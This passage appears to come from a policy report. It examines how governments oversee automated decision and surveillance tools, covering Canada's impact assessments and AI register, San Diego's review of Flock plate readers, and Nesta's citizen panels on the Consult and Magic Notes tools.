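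The most direct gap is that officials can inspect the decision tree and its records, while applicants see a refusal letter and try to guess the reason. One forum user described a friend who needed a visa for a four-hour stop on the way to Japan. The friend reported having C$1,500 for the stop, but his refusal letter gave insufficient finances as the reason. "Is this not enough?" the user asked. Others advised applicants to show that they owned property or had a job to return to, basing this on other people's cases rather than on the actual criteria.

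A second gap concerns nationality. The documents present a uniform procedure, but applicants asked whether their passport, an American visa or the office handling their application would affect the result. The assessment discusses bias testing for gender but, according to Das and colleagues, does not substantially address nationality or wealth. The omission is surprising because the department first used the software on applicants from two countries.

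The third gap concerns losses that remain even if the department later reverses a refusal. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November, after officials had refused an earlier application for them to visit. An approval in January would have come too late. The questionnaire includes questions about how long effects last and whether they are reversible, so a department could count such losses if it first recognised that missing a birth or a wedding is a lasting effect.

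The study is better evidence of confusion than of harm from the software. The three visa topics made up about 5 per cent of the posts, or roughly 160, and people who were refused or waited a long time have more reason to post than people whose visas arrived on time. The researchers also had no comparable posts from before 2018. Officers make all the refusals, so vague letters would be a problem even without the software. Publishing the decision tree would not have helped the man with C$1,500 much, because a person judged his finances and he needed a letter saying how much money would have been enough.

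The effect on waiting times is also uncertain. Das and colleagues argue that the software helps people with straightforward applications most and does little for people with complex ones. That depends on how managers use the time saved. If officers spend 20 minutes on each of 100 applications, half of them routine, cutting the time for the routine half by 87 per cent saves about 14 hours. If the officers spend those hours on the other 50 applications, everyone may get a faster answer, but if the department cuts staff, only the routine applicants gain. Comparing average waits for each group before and after 2022 would help to test the claim.

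### How many systems have an assessment

Canada published its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 organisations. About 39 per cent of the systems, or 160, were in production, and 44 per cent were still in development. About 86 per cent were for government employees, and many of these were tools for searching, translating or summarising documents.

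The best available figure on published assessments comes from a separate inventory by the Starling Centre at Western University. Das and colleagues report that it found public government assessments for only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools, or about 12. This is not a compliance rate, because some of those tools may be too old for the directive to cover or may not affect decisions about anyone. A compliance rate would require knowing how many systems the directive covers, and the fields that the study lists for the federal register do not include an impact level. Adding the level and a link to each assessment would be a small change that would let anyone see which assessments were missing.

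The register also reveals little about how staff use the systems. It rarely describes staff training, the software's likely errors or what an officer should do with a result. For example, the border agency lists a search tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal information. The entry barely explains how officers review the flags, so a traveller cannot tell whether a flag leads to a second look or an automatic search. About a quarter of the register's entries also do not specify what data the system uses.

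Some tools may be missing from the register. Since 2018 the immigration department has used Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that condenses visa applications into summaries for officers. The researchers could not find it in the register under that name. Immigration lawyers worried that officers were relying on Chinook's summaries instead of reading the full applications. The department says that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. The directive's definition is broader than AI and includes summaries that help officers decide eligibility. But Chinook predates April 2020, so the directive would apply only if the department had changed it significantly since.

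### Using a Dutch register for participation

The Dutch national register is much broader, with over 1,300 algorithms from more than 500 organisations, including cities. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tested whether outsiders could use a register to examine a system in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*. They chose the entry for Avola in one Dutch city's own register, which lists 18 algorithms in use. Avola applies the legal rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers.

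The study involved four municipal employees, two members of an ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations. The researchers drew a map of the system from the register and other public documents. Six of the eight participants then marked what was missing or unclear, and the researchers used the results to work out how the safeguards might fail.

The participants quickly found gaps in the entry. It stated that the city had completed data protection and fundamental rights assessments, but not who had taken part or what they had found. The city let the researchers read the rights assessment. Under the question of how the city measured Avola's errors, it had written that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached". Without a number, it is hard to see how the city knew they were marginal. The form was meant to encourage discussion with citizens and outside groups,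 but the city had lacked the capacity to organise it.

One participant suggested that out-of-date records could mislead Avola. The researchers traced how a caseworker might then trust its result and wrongly deny someone benefits, and how handling complaints one at a time might never reveal a pattern. They did not find that this had happened, but South Africa's wrongful grant refusals began with the same kind of error. The ombudsman's staff were less impressed by the exercise. They wanted to know how a decision affected a person, and one said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

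The study included no benefit recipients, so it shows what knowledgeable intermediaries can do with a register but not whether claimants can use one. De Troya and colleagues cite evidence that registers also discipline agencies, which have to list their systems and check their safeguards. That may be the more realistic benefit, because a claimant with an unexplained refusal is unlikely to search a list of 1,300 algorithms, though an ombudsman or a journalist might.

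### Similar duties in the European Union and the United States

The EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems could affect fundamental rights before first using them. They will have to describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and how complaints will work, and then notify a regulator. Technical testing is mainly the supplier's job. The law's introductory text suggests involving affected groups but does not require it.

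This duty was to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package that would postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest. The EU's member governments have since given the package final approval, according to *EU AI Act*, an alert from the law firm Shumaker. So a city that introduces a welfare model today probably does not have to complete the assessment yet.

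A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 gave US federal agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal. Agencies must also seek feedback from users and the public where they judge it appropriate. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive the safeguards, and limited pilots can be exempt. Canada's rule is stricter on pilots because it applies as soon as a pilot affects a real client.

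### Whether self-assessment slows deployment

The Canadian process probably adds little time for most systems. A Level I system needs no outside reviewer. At the higher levels, the peer review guide suggests allowing one to three months, much of which can overlap with development and security checks. The visa software took about four years to go from a pilot to worldwide use, but its early stages predate the directive, and the department released the assessment only days before the final expansion. These dates give no evidence that the questionnaire delayed the rollout.

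An assessment can still improve a system without delaying its launch. A team that expects a Level III rating might add an appeal process or better data checks to earn the deduction. Applicants benefit if these precautions work, but the same deduction may remove the requirement for a human decision even if the team has only improved its paperwork.

The rule is a full review gate only at Level IV, where ministers outside the department must approve the system. Below that, the department answers the questions, chooses the reviewer and decides whether to go ahead. Ben Green's proposal would instead make approval by an outside body a condition of use. A modest improvement would be to require the department to publish each assessment in draft 60 days before launch and respond to comments. For the visa software, that would have added at most two months to a four-year rollout, and applicants from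 the newly included countries could have asked what evidence showed that it would work for them.

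## San Diego's surveillance ordinance: what mandatory review did to the timetable

Canadian departments mostly approve their own systems, but in San Diego, California, a department that wants a new surveillance tool needs the approval of the elected City Council, after a citizen board gives its opinion. A 2022 ordinance set this procedure for surveillance tools in general, most of which make no decisions about people. Automated licence plate readers come closest to an automated decision system. A camera photographs each passing car, and software converts the plate to text and stores it with the time and place. Police can search these records or receive an alert about a wanted car. If the software misreads one character, the resulting false positive may lead officers to stop the wrong driver.

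The ordinance also applied to tools the city already had. The council allowed one year to review them and then extended the period to four, but two months before the later deadline, 24 tools still had not been reviewed. Much of this delay had little to do with the reviews.

### Streetlights with cameras in them

In about 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors that could report traffic and free parking spaces. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article republished by PANA, a group that works with immigrants and refugees, reports that the Sustainability Department proposed the lights and that the police took well over a year to realise that 3,000 of them contained cameras. The police began using the footage in 2018, including to investigate a fatal shooting at a restaurant. Cities Today reports that the public learned of this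 only later. In September 2020 Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered staff to switch off the sensors and cameras until the city had an ordinance.

A review in 2016 would have examined a traffic project and might well have passed it. But the ordinance ties each approval to stated purposes and places, so a department that wants to use a tool for something else has to go back to the council.

### What a department has to do

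The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) describes the procedure, whose main steps date from 2022:

1. The department writes a surveillance impact report, which covers the tool's purpose, locations, cost, likely effects on civil rights, record in other cities and alternatives.
2. It writes a use policy, a set of legally enforceable rules on matters such as who may see the data and how long the city keeps them.
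3. It holds at least one public meeting in each council district where it will use the tool.
4. The Privacy Advisory Board examines both documents. It can recommend approval, recommend changes, object or make no recommendation. If it does not act within 90 days, the department can go to the council anyway.
5. The City Council votes. It has to find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that civil rights will be safe, and that no effective alternative would cost less and affect rights less.
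6. Each year the department reports on how it used the tool, the board advises again, and the council decides whether the use may continue.

The board only advises, and the council has repeatedly gone against it. The council's decision is binding, subject to the mayor's veto, although Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) describes both bodies as having to approve a tool. The annual vote makes the procedure stronger than most, because a tool that passes review once can still be rejected later. The ordinance also exempts emergencies that threaten death, serious injury or major property damage, so it would not have forced the city to wait in a crisis like South Africa's in May 2020.

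### Three hundred tools in one year

In July 2023 the mayor's office reported that more than 300 technologies needed review, according to StateScoop. A department that used a tool throughout the city had to hold a meeting in each of the nine council districts. The police had about 70 tools and so faced 630 meetings (70 × 9), or about 12 a week for a year. All 300 tools would require 2,700 meetings.

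The council voted unanimously that month to move the deadline from September 2023 to September 2026 (KPBS, *San Diego City Council extends deadline for approval of city's surveillance technology*, 2023). By then the board had advised on two proposed police tools, streetlight cameras and plate readers, but hundreds of existing tools still needed review.

Even to finish in four years, the board, which normally meets once a month, would have had to review about six tools at every meeting. Submitting existing tools at the guide's minimum rate of one a month would have taken 25 years.

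During the extension, departments could keep using most of their existing tools under existing contracts. The delay therefore caused the police almost no disruption, but residents waited up to three more years for an account of what the city was using. The usual drawback of mandatory review, a delay in getting the benefits of a sound system, applied only to new tools. For existing tools, the extension delayed the discovery of any faults, and departments gained little by finishing their paperwork early.

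### The exemptions of January 2024

Besides extending the deadline, the council shortened the list in January 2024 by approving amendments that Mayor Todd Gloria had recommended. The City of San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) cites "unintended administrative consequences" and the wish for a clearer law as the reasons.

This had some merit. The ordinance defines surveillance technology as almost any software or device that collects, stores or analyses information that could be linked to a person. Without exclusions, that would cover much of what an ordinary office uses. The amended ordinance excludes printers, radios, medical equipment and sensors that detect whether a parking space is free, which few people would want to see go through a public hearing.

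Other exemptions are harder to justify as housekeeping. KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024) identifies the two that privacy advocates had most reason to oppose. The digital rights group EFF called the amendments a "stunning reversal". The ordinance also exempts police officers assigned to federal task forces, but only for that work. The police chief had argued that federal agencies forbid those officers to disclose what they use. Brian Hofer, who chaired the equivalent commission in Oakland and advised San Diego's campaigners, told the San Diego Reader that nearly everything the chief had said about this was untrue.

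The most important exclusion for automated decisions is probably the one for software that the police use to analyse data from approved or exempted tools. A program that searches camera recordings for suspicious patterns may therefore not need the nine public meetings and council vote that the camera itself may require.

A dispute in 2026 showed how much depends on such definitions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the police had signed a deal for Nova, another product from Flock Safety, which supplies the plate-reading software. Nobody had told the board. The city attorney's representative said the agreement was only a trial and not a surveillance technology for the board to consider, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026). Canada's directive, by contrast, does not exempt trials that affect real clients. The board's chair, Tim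 Blood, then asked for a formal role in deciding what counts as surveillance technology, as Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026) reports. That change would be useful because departments that want to avoid a review now help decide whether they need one.

### Where the delay came from

The record suggests that San Diego's four-year timetable had several separate causes and that mandatory review was only one of them, so the case does not show that review itself takes four years.

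| Cause | What happened | A remedy that keeps the review |
|---|---|---|
| The board's examination | At most 90 days for each tool before the department may move on | Send the riskiest tools first |
| District meetings | Nine for each citywide tool | Discuss many tools at one meeting |
| A broad definition | More than 300 tools on the list | Exempt office equipment, but not police software |
| Late inventories and paperwork | Departments spent the first year finding their tools, and few then submitted any | Set a deadline for each department |
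| Thin staffing | No paid privacy staff, and empty seats on the board | Hire specialists and fill the seats |

The plate readers give the best measure of the delay caused by the review alone, because the police could not start using them without approval. The City of San Diego's *Crime-Solving Cameras First to Receive Authorization Under Surveillance Ordinance* (2023) reports that the whole process took nearly eight months, ending in November 2023. That included the vote on the contract, and the city would have needed some of the time to negotiate with suppliers anyway. The review therefore delayed the plate readers, which covered 500 streetlights and which many residents opposed, by at most eight months.

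Requiring a separate meeting in each district for every police device was a flaw in the ordinance's design. If one meeting per district could have covered all 70 devices, the police would have needed nine meetings instead of 630. Residents might also have been more likely to attend, since few people have time for a separate meeting on each device.

Departments also had plenty of time that they did not use. KPBS (2024) reported in July 2024, nearly two years after the ordinance passed, that departments had identified hundreds of tools but sent few to the board, which had unfilled seats. Many of those departments answered to Gloria, who had lobbied for both the extension and the exemptions. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board offered a more sympathetic explanation than obstruction. In its November 2025 memo, *PAB Review and Recommendation of the San Diego Police Department's Amended 2025*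 (2025), it observed that the city had no paid professional privacy staff, as other cities do, so the work fell to people who might lack the training for it.

The 90-day limit does not fully excuse the board. If the departments had delivered 300 sets of documents on time, a board that meets monthly could not have read them properly. Most tools would have gone to the council without its advice, because the limit prevents a long queue by letting tools skip the review.

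The police eventually cleared their backlog by bringing it all to the council at once. On 9 December 2025, 27 months after the original deadline, the council voted on 54 police use policies in one session of almost six hours, including public comment. That is an average of less than seven minutes per policy, and the council probably spent most of the session on two of them. The vote shows that the number of tools did not make the backlog impossible to clear, but council members probably did not give all 54 policies much thought.

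### When the deadline arrived

The extended deadline was 9 September 2026. In April, a mayoral adviser told the board that the city would submit about 24 more technologies and expected to finish reviewing them by September. By July, the departments were still preparing the documents, and the adviser now expected the review to start by September rather than finish, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026). The technologies belonged to about 11 departments, including the library, parks and the city attorney's office, and some were programs for recording phone calls.

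The board then cancelled its August meeting. *Privacy Advisory Board* (Blood, 2026), a notice to members, listed the next regular meeting for 10 September, the day after the deadline. Unless the board held a special meeting, the 24 tools missed the deadline.

It is unclear whether any department switched off a tool as a result. According to the guide, existing tools must go through the full procedure from that date, and a department must stop using any tool the council has not approved within four meetings of first considering it. This is a proper stop rule, but the count starts only when the council takes up the item, so it never starts for a department that submits nothing. A simpler rule would end the authority to use a tool on a fixed date unless the council had voted by then.

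Missing the deadline probably had modest consequences, because the police tools, which could do the most harm, had already gone before the council. The 54 police tools and the 24 that came late total 78, about a quarter of the original list. Other departments may have won approval for some tools in between, but exemptions and inventory corrections probably removed far more tools from the list than the council ever voted on.

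### The plate readers, approved against advice

The police proposed the new network in 2023, with cameras from Ubicquia and plate-reading software from Flock. The board advised the council to reject the proposal as written because the police had not supplied information that the ordinance required. In its summary, reproduced in OB Rag's *San Diego's Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023), the board accepted that the police were short of staff and needed help to solve crimes, but said it could not judge the system without examining the supplier's privacy and security practices. According to OB Rag's *San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board Needs a Re-Set* (2023), a commentary from that July, the police replied that they did not need to answer all the board's questions.

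The council approved the cameras and license plate readers by a vote of 6 to 3 on 1 August 2023, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). The contract ran for five years. The first annual review did not reach the council until December 2025, more than two years after the approval, according to OB Rag's *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?* (2025).

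By then the board and the police were on better terms. The board's November 2025 memo thanked the department for its cooperation, yet still advised the council to stop the readers until the police had made four changes:

- Obtain a written statement from Flock that it had followed the use policy, had shared no data beyond what the police had reported, and had suffered no breach.
- Have a qualified person check Flock's security audits regularly. The audit that Flock had supplied did not cover privacy, and nobody at the city seemed to be reading such audits.
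- Summarise residents' complaints fully and answer them.
- Write down which duties belong to the police and which to the city's IT department.

None of these would have removed a camera or prevented a legitimate search. The first is weaker than it looks because it relies on Flock's word. The board asked for it because the police could probably see only who opened the data within their own part of Flock's system, not who had access to the underlying servers. An independent technical audit would have been better evidence, if Flock had allowed one.

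The board also asked for figures that would show whether the readers worked. The police reported that the readers had helped in 11 homicide cases but did not give the total number of homicides. Judging the readers' effect would also require an estimate of how many of the 11 cases detectives would have solved without them. The ordinance lets the council approve a tool only if its benefits outweigh its costs, but the council had no good measure of either.

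Hundreds of people spoke at the December meeting, most of them against the license plate readers. The council approved 52 of the 54 policies unanimously. It approved the streetlight cameras by 6 to 2 and the plate readers by 5 to 3, with one member absent, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology to* (2025). Times of San Diego's *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition* (2025) notes that the police had made changes with the board's help and would need the council's approval again each year.

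The council's two leaders added a request the next day in *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia* (LaCava and Lee, 2025). They asked the police to seek information from other suppliers because changes in federal policy had made residents worry about the safety of the data. The request was not a condition, and the readers stayed on while the police considered it.

### From the budget dispute to the shutdown

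On 30 April 2026 the board considered the police department's next annual report. It accepted 53 of the 54 tools on the understanding that the police would immediately follow its recommendations. It unanimously rejected continued use of the remaining tool, the plate readers, until the police had followed them. The minutes summarise 38 public comments, none in favour of the readers. This record of objections is much fuller than the meeting counts behind the legibility trap in Allegheny County, but the council was just as free to ignore it.

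In June the debate shifted to the cost of the cameras and readers, about $2 million a year. Some council members questioned paying for them while the city was cutting library hours. Raul Campillo called this a false comparison and said the readers had caught killers in his district. Sean Elo-Rivera and Vivian Moreno were concerned about collecting private information while federal immigration enforcement was growing. The final budget restored some library hours and did not cut the readers, as KPBS's *Some library hours restored in San Diego budget, license plate reader tech* (2026) reports.

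The majority in favor of the readers collapsed within five months. PANA sued the city at the end of September, arguing that the readers invaded people's privacy (OB Rag, *City of San Diego and Police Department Sued for Use of Flock*, 2026). In October Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the readers several times, withdrew his support because families feared that immigration agents were using them. On 21 October a council committee voted to end their use, but the decision still needed the full council's approval and the mayor could veto it (Bowen, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*, 2026).

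The police announced the same day that officers could no longer give "other" as the reason for a search (Hargrove and Balc, 2026, *San Diego police will no longer use "other" as reason for searching*). The board's guide had recommended in March that such systems refuse any search without a traceable incident number. An auditor who finds "other" in a log is unlikely to be able to tell whether the search was proper.

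On 12 November reporters revealed that the police had allegedly used the readers to track one of their own officers and a victim of domestic violence during an internal investigation. Campillo, until then a strong supporter of the programme, called for its suspension and an audit. The mayor promised not to use his veto. *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a KPBS report republished by PANA, quotes his statement that Flock and the city's use of the readers had "clearly lost public trust". The 2024 amendments exempt tools that the city uses to investigate its own employees, but this probably would not excuse a search of readers that the council had authorised under a separate policy.

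The council president moved the annual review forward from December to 16 November, and the members present voted 7 to 0 to end the use of the plate readers. They also withdrew permission for the streetlight cameras. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) reports that vote as 5 to 2, while KOGO News' *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras* (2026) describes both decisions as unanimous. By noon the next day all but two administrators had lost access. San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut down its fixed network of plate readers.

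### How much the board's advice counted

| Date of advice | What the board advised on the plate readers | What the council did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Reject the proposal as written | Approved it in August, 6 to 3 |
| November 2025 | Stop until the police make four changes | Continued it in December, 5 to 3 |
| April 2026 | Reject continued use until the police follow the recommendations | Kept the funding in June; ended the use in November, 7 to 0 |

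The council followed the board's third recommendation after more than six months, and went further than the board had asked. The members who changed sides cited fear of immigration enforcement and the alleged misuse, not the missing audits or the unclear division of duties. Other cities were also leaving Flock. The Los Angeles police announced in July that they would stop working with the company over its use of data (Balc, 2026, *After Flock Safety backlash, San Diego could become largest city to shut*). San Diego might well have done the same even without a privacy board.

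The annual vote probably made stopping easier, because it gave the council a regular occasion to withdraw permission in the middle of a five-year contract, though the council could also have cut the funding in June. The shutdown did not settle whether the readers were worth having. If they helped to solve murders, San Diego has lost that benefit, and it never collected the figures that would show how large it was.

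In Oakland, whose experience Hofer said had most influenced San Diego's ordinance, a Privacy Advisory Commission likewise reviews surveillance tools and advises the elected council, which decides. Oakland's council has also overruled its advisers on this technology, approving a new Flock contract in December 2025 that the commission had opposed. One contract does not show how often the council follows the commission or how quickly the commission works, but it suggests that even a longer-established advisory body can be overruled on the most disputed tools.

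A city could give such a board more influence without letting it overrule elected politicians, for example by requiring two-thirds of the whole council to override its objections. In San Diego, that would have taken six of the nine votes. The council would still have approved the plate readers in August 2023, but the five votes to keep them in December 2025 would not have been enough.

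## Britain's citizen panels on public-sector AI tools

The British research and innovation foundation Nesta asks a new group of ordinary people to review a single AI tool in an afternoon, whereas the members of San Diego's privacy board reviewed tools month after month. In 2025 Nesta ran 36 workshops with 281 people on two tools: Consult, which sorts the public's replies to government consultations, and Magic Notes, which writes up social workers' meetings. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, funded the work with a grant.

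Neither tool decides anyone's case. Consult is not an automated decision system, because its output concerns public opinion, not a person or a case. Magic Notes is borderline, because its summaries go into people's files, where they can influence later decisions about care. Canada's directive would probably cover a federal tool that did this.

### What happens in a session

Nesta uses deliberative polling, in which the same people answer survey questions before and after they learn about a subject and discuss it. Nesta's *The AI Social Readiness process* and the reports on the two tools describe the steps:

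1. An independent expert assesses the tool against a standard list of risks, such as inaccuracy, unfair results and loss of privacy, mostly using information from the developer.
2. Nesta turns the assessment into short videos. Its own staff, an AI expert and the developer check the scripts for accuracy and balance.
3. A recruitment agency finds people who broadly reflect the British population in age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and social class. They receive £70 for an online session or £90 for one in London, Manchester or Newcastle.
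4. Groups of about eight meet for three and a half hours with a facilitator. They first learn about AI in general, then about the public service and the tool, and discuss its benefits, risks and possible safeguards.
5. Each person votes privately on a screen. The groups don't have to agree on a verdict, because Nesta adds up the individual answers from all 18 sessions.
6. Nesta condenses the results into a Social Readiness Advisory Label, a short summary with five approval ratings, the main likes and worries, and recommendations. A longer report includes the developer's reply.

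Each session has nine discussions of 5 to 12 minutes, so a group talks for 45 to 108 minutes in total. That gives it time to ask good questions but not to investigate the answers.

The label is only advisory, so the process counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder of participation. Nesta's reports also set no minimum score for a tool, so a developer cannot fail.

### Consult

A department that asks for views on a proposed law may receive thousands of written replies. The AI tool Consult uses a large language model (at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o) to suggest themes in the replies. Officials choose which themes to keep, and Consult sorts the replies under them. Futurescot's *New poll shows public in favour of AI Consult tool* reports that a government team called the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built the tool, and that officials first used it on a Scottish consultation about lip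 fillers.

Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports how 144 people assessed a tool for this purpose in May and June 2025. Sixty per cent felt positive about its use, 22 per cent neutral and 18 per cent negative. Fewer were comfortable with the level of risk (42 per cent) or thought the benefits outweighed it (45 per cent). Many participants evidently liked the idea but wanted the developers to do more work on the tool.

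Their biggest worry was that somebody would manipulate the software by feeding it misleading text. More than three-quarters were still concerned after hearing the developers' plans to prevent this. The worry is reasonable, since a lobby group could submit thousands of replies worded to create a theme. Many groups were also uncomfortable with relying on an American company's model. When asked to choose up to three safeguards, 85 per cent included human oversight.

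The share who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 34 per cent before the session to 45 per cent after it. This is a rise of 11 percentage points, or about a third of the starting level, though Nesta calls it an "11% increase". Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Social Readiness* adds that comfort with AI in public services rose by 12 per cent and the belief that such AI will benefit society by 16 per cent, but gives no starting levels. These two figures are almost certainly percentage points too, since it also writes the trust increase as a percentage.

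All these rises concern public-sector AI in general. The 60 per cent figure for Consult comes from a question that Nesta asked only after the discussion, so it does not show that anyone became more favourable to Consult.

### Magic Notes

Magic Notes, made by the British company Beam, records a social worker's meeting, transcribes it and drafts a summary in the council's own format. The social worker corrects the draft before adding it to the file. In September and October 2025, 137 people assessed the tool: 101 members of the public in 13 groups, and 36 people receiving social care in five separate groups. The ratings below come from Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* and the Consult report, and exclude the 36 people receiving care.

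| Share who agreed after the discussion | Consult | Magic Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about its use | 60% | 83% |
| Value its benefits | 71% | 87% |
| Comfortable with the level of risk | 42% | 72% |
| Benefits outweigh the risks | 45% | 74% |
| It will benefit the service | 67% | 86% |

Magic Notes may be the better tool, but its panel also started out more trusting, with 46 per cent trusting public bodies to use AI responsibly. Only 13 per cent were satisfied with existing social care, so almost any help may have looked attractive. Panel members also learned that 93 per cent of social workers in pilot studies valued the tool and wanted to keep it, which Nesta describes as a key factor in their judgement. Although the panel was independent of the developer, Beam, most of its evidence was not, because Nesta's information came mainly from users' own reports in surveys and interviews across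 more than 50 council pilots, and from tests by Beam's engineers.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, later interviewed 39 social workers at 17 councils about transcription tools of this kind. Many reported saving time. However, Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* that councils' evaluations prioritised efficiency over the effects on people, and that social workers disagreed widely about accuracy and about who was responsible for oversight. One of Nesta's participants had already asked whether social workers busy enough to need the tool would check its notes.

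Among the service users, 75 per cent were positive about Magic Notes. Nesta found no statistically significant difference between their ratings and the public's, but with only 36 service users, a simple comparison of percentages would need a gap of about 16 points to reach significance. In discussion, service users more often than the public complained that the existing notes were inaccurate, asked why nobody had involved service users in testing, and suggested that social workers share the summaries with them. Sharing the summaries would take few resources and would add a check by someone who was present and has good reason to read carefully.

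### What the developers accepted

According to Nesta, both developers accepted every recommendation. Their replies, published with the results, show what this meant in practice.

| Tool | Recommendation | What the developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Deal with manipulation and environmental cost | Working with academics on manipulation, including simulated attacks; considering how to measure environmental cost |
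| Consult | Explore alternatives to OpenAI's model | Already testing others, but OpenAI's had performed best |
| Consult | Count development and maintenance costs | Gave the model fees for one consultation (under £240); hoped to publish other costs later |
| Consult | Consider involving the public in research for future versions | Would do so if it changed how people respond to consultations |
| Consult | Explore features for keeping records of decisions | Would work out good practice with the officials who use the tool |
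| Magic Notes | Involve service users in research and pilots | Several pilots had already consulted them; keen to do more |
| Magic Notes | Develop top-up training | New modules in development |
| Magic Notes | Encourage social workers to check summaries closely | Had recently added a prompt for missing topics; exploring more features |
| Magic Notes | Bring councils together to share lessons | Already held events; wanted to do more |
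| Magic Notes | Consider features that spot patterns in people's cases | Keen to develop them with public bodies |

Most of the work that the developers described as finished was under way before the panels met, and the rest of what they described was only planned or intended. The Incubator said the process had confirmed that many of its decisions were "on the right lines". Neither developer appears to have published a later account of what it completed, so it is hard to identify a change that a panel caused. In Amsterdam, by contrast, the developers removed variables from the welfare model after benefit recipients objected to them.

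Some recommendations were also easy to accept. Beam's prompt for missing topics may make a report more complete, but it will not catch a false sentence. Following the suggestion about spotting patterns would make Beam's product larger and closer to an automated decision system, since software that finds patterns in a family's history could end up flagging the family. Nesta says that such an extension would need a new assessment, as would any change that removed human approval or made the tool less accurate, but it leaves the developer to arrange one.

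The participants' more demanding advice was for the councils. They wanted spot checks by managers, clear rules for when someone refuses to be recorded, and monitoring of whether the tool shortens waiting lists. Beam could encourage these measures but could not promise them on a council's behalf, and Nesta's report includes no reply from the councils.

### Asking after the rollout had begun

More than 100 councils were piloting Magic Notes when the panel met. Some participants asked why nobody had consulted the public sooner, and in response Nesta recommended that councils consult the public before deciding to deploy a tool. Nesta's *Successfully embedding AI in public services will require public oversight* had already criticised earlier government systems for going into use without proper public consultation.

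There is a case for waiting until some pilots have finished, because a panel that meets before any trial can judge only the developer's predictions. The public seems to agree. *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust* reports that, in a survey of 2,050 adults that Nesta commissioned in November 2025, 27 per cent wanted consultation while a tool is being tested and 28 per cent wanted it after the trial but before full rollout. But a pilot in 100 councils is close to a full rollout. A panel that met after three or four pilots would have had some evidence to discuss, and far fewer councils would have had to change course if it had objected.

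Nobody had to wait for the panel, and the tool continued to spread. Social Enterprise UK later said the tool had reached 65,000 practitioners in more than 200 organisations, including councils, health services and employment services.

### What the rise in trust can show

In the Magic Notes sessions, the share of participants, including service users, who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 46 to 58 per cent, a net gain of about 16 people in each panel.

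Nesta's reports describe no control group, so they cannot separate the possible causes. The videos alone might have produced the whole rise, since they explained the safeguards to people who mostly knew little about the subject. People who had just spent a pleasant, paid afternoon with the organisers may also have given more generous answers, and participants rated their enjoyment at about 9 out of 10. One said that the government asking the public at all gave them some confidence. That effect may be genuine, but it depends on being asked. Other studies of similar exercises have used control groups. One of them, *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024), found that support rose among Norwegians who took part.

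Participants also worried less about each tool than about AI in general. This does not mean that discussion calmed them, because the two questions were about different things. Someone can fear AI in policing but be relaxed about note-taking software, both before and after a workshop.

A better design would randomly assign recruits to a group that only answers the survey, a group that also watches the videos, or a group that watches and discusses them. Nesta measured the effect only on the day, so surveying everyone again three months later would show whether it lasts.

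### Whether outsiders would trust the label

Even a lasting change in 281 people would not measurably change national opinion. The panels can affect public trust only if people who did not attend hear about the label and believe it, and neither assessment tested this. Nesta could do so cheaply by showing the label to half of a national survey sample and comparing the two halves' answers.

Nesta has published two different figures for the share of the public that trusts the public sector to use AI responsibly. Its announcement gave 40 per cent, but its *Five essential insights* gives 23 per cent, apparently from the same survey. If the lower figure is right, both panels began far more trusting than the country as a whole. In the survey, 41 per cent leaned towards the view that AI is dangerous or unproven and should not be used in the public sector, while 29 per cent preferred wide adoption.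 When asked which should matter more in choosing a tool, 46 per cent picked public support and 18 per cent financial considerations.

Press coverage left out some of the context of the results. Futurescot reported that 60 per cent were positive about AI in public services, although the question was only about Consult. Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) attributed the finding that 86 per cent expected Magic Notes to improve social care to "a separate survey", when it came from the workshops themselves. Readers of either article could easily mistake the views of people who had spent an afternoon on one tool for ordinary public opinion.

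There are also reasons to doubt the process's independence. The developers checked the scripts, and Nesta lists staff from both among its advisers. Kathy Peach, who directs the Nesta centre responsible, described the process as "helping people to overcome initial concerns they may have about a tool". That is an odd aim for a review, because some concerns are correct. Developers also volunteer their tools, so those who expect a good result are the most likely to take part. Nesta does publish unwelcome findings, such as the low comfort with Consult's risks and the complaint about timing, which counts in its favour. A label that led a council to reject a tool would probably make the scheme more credible than several favourable labels would.

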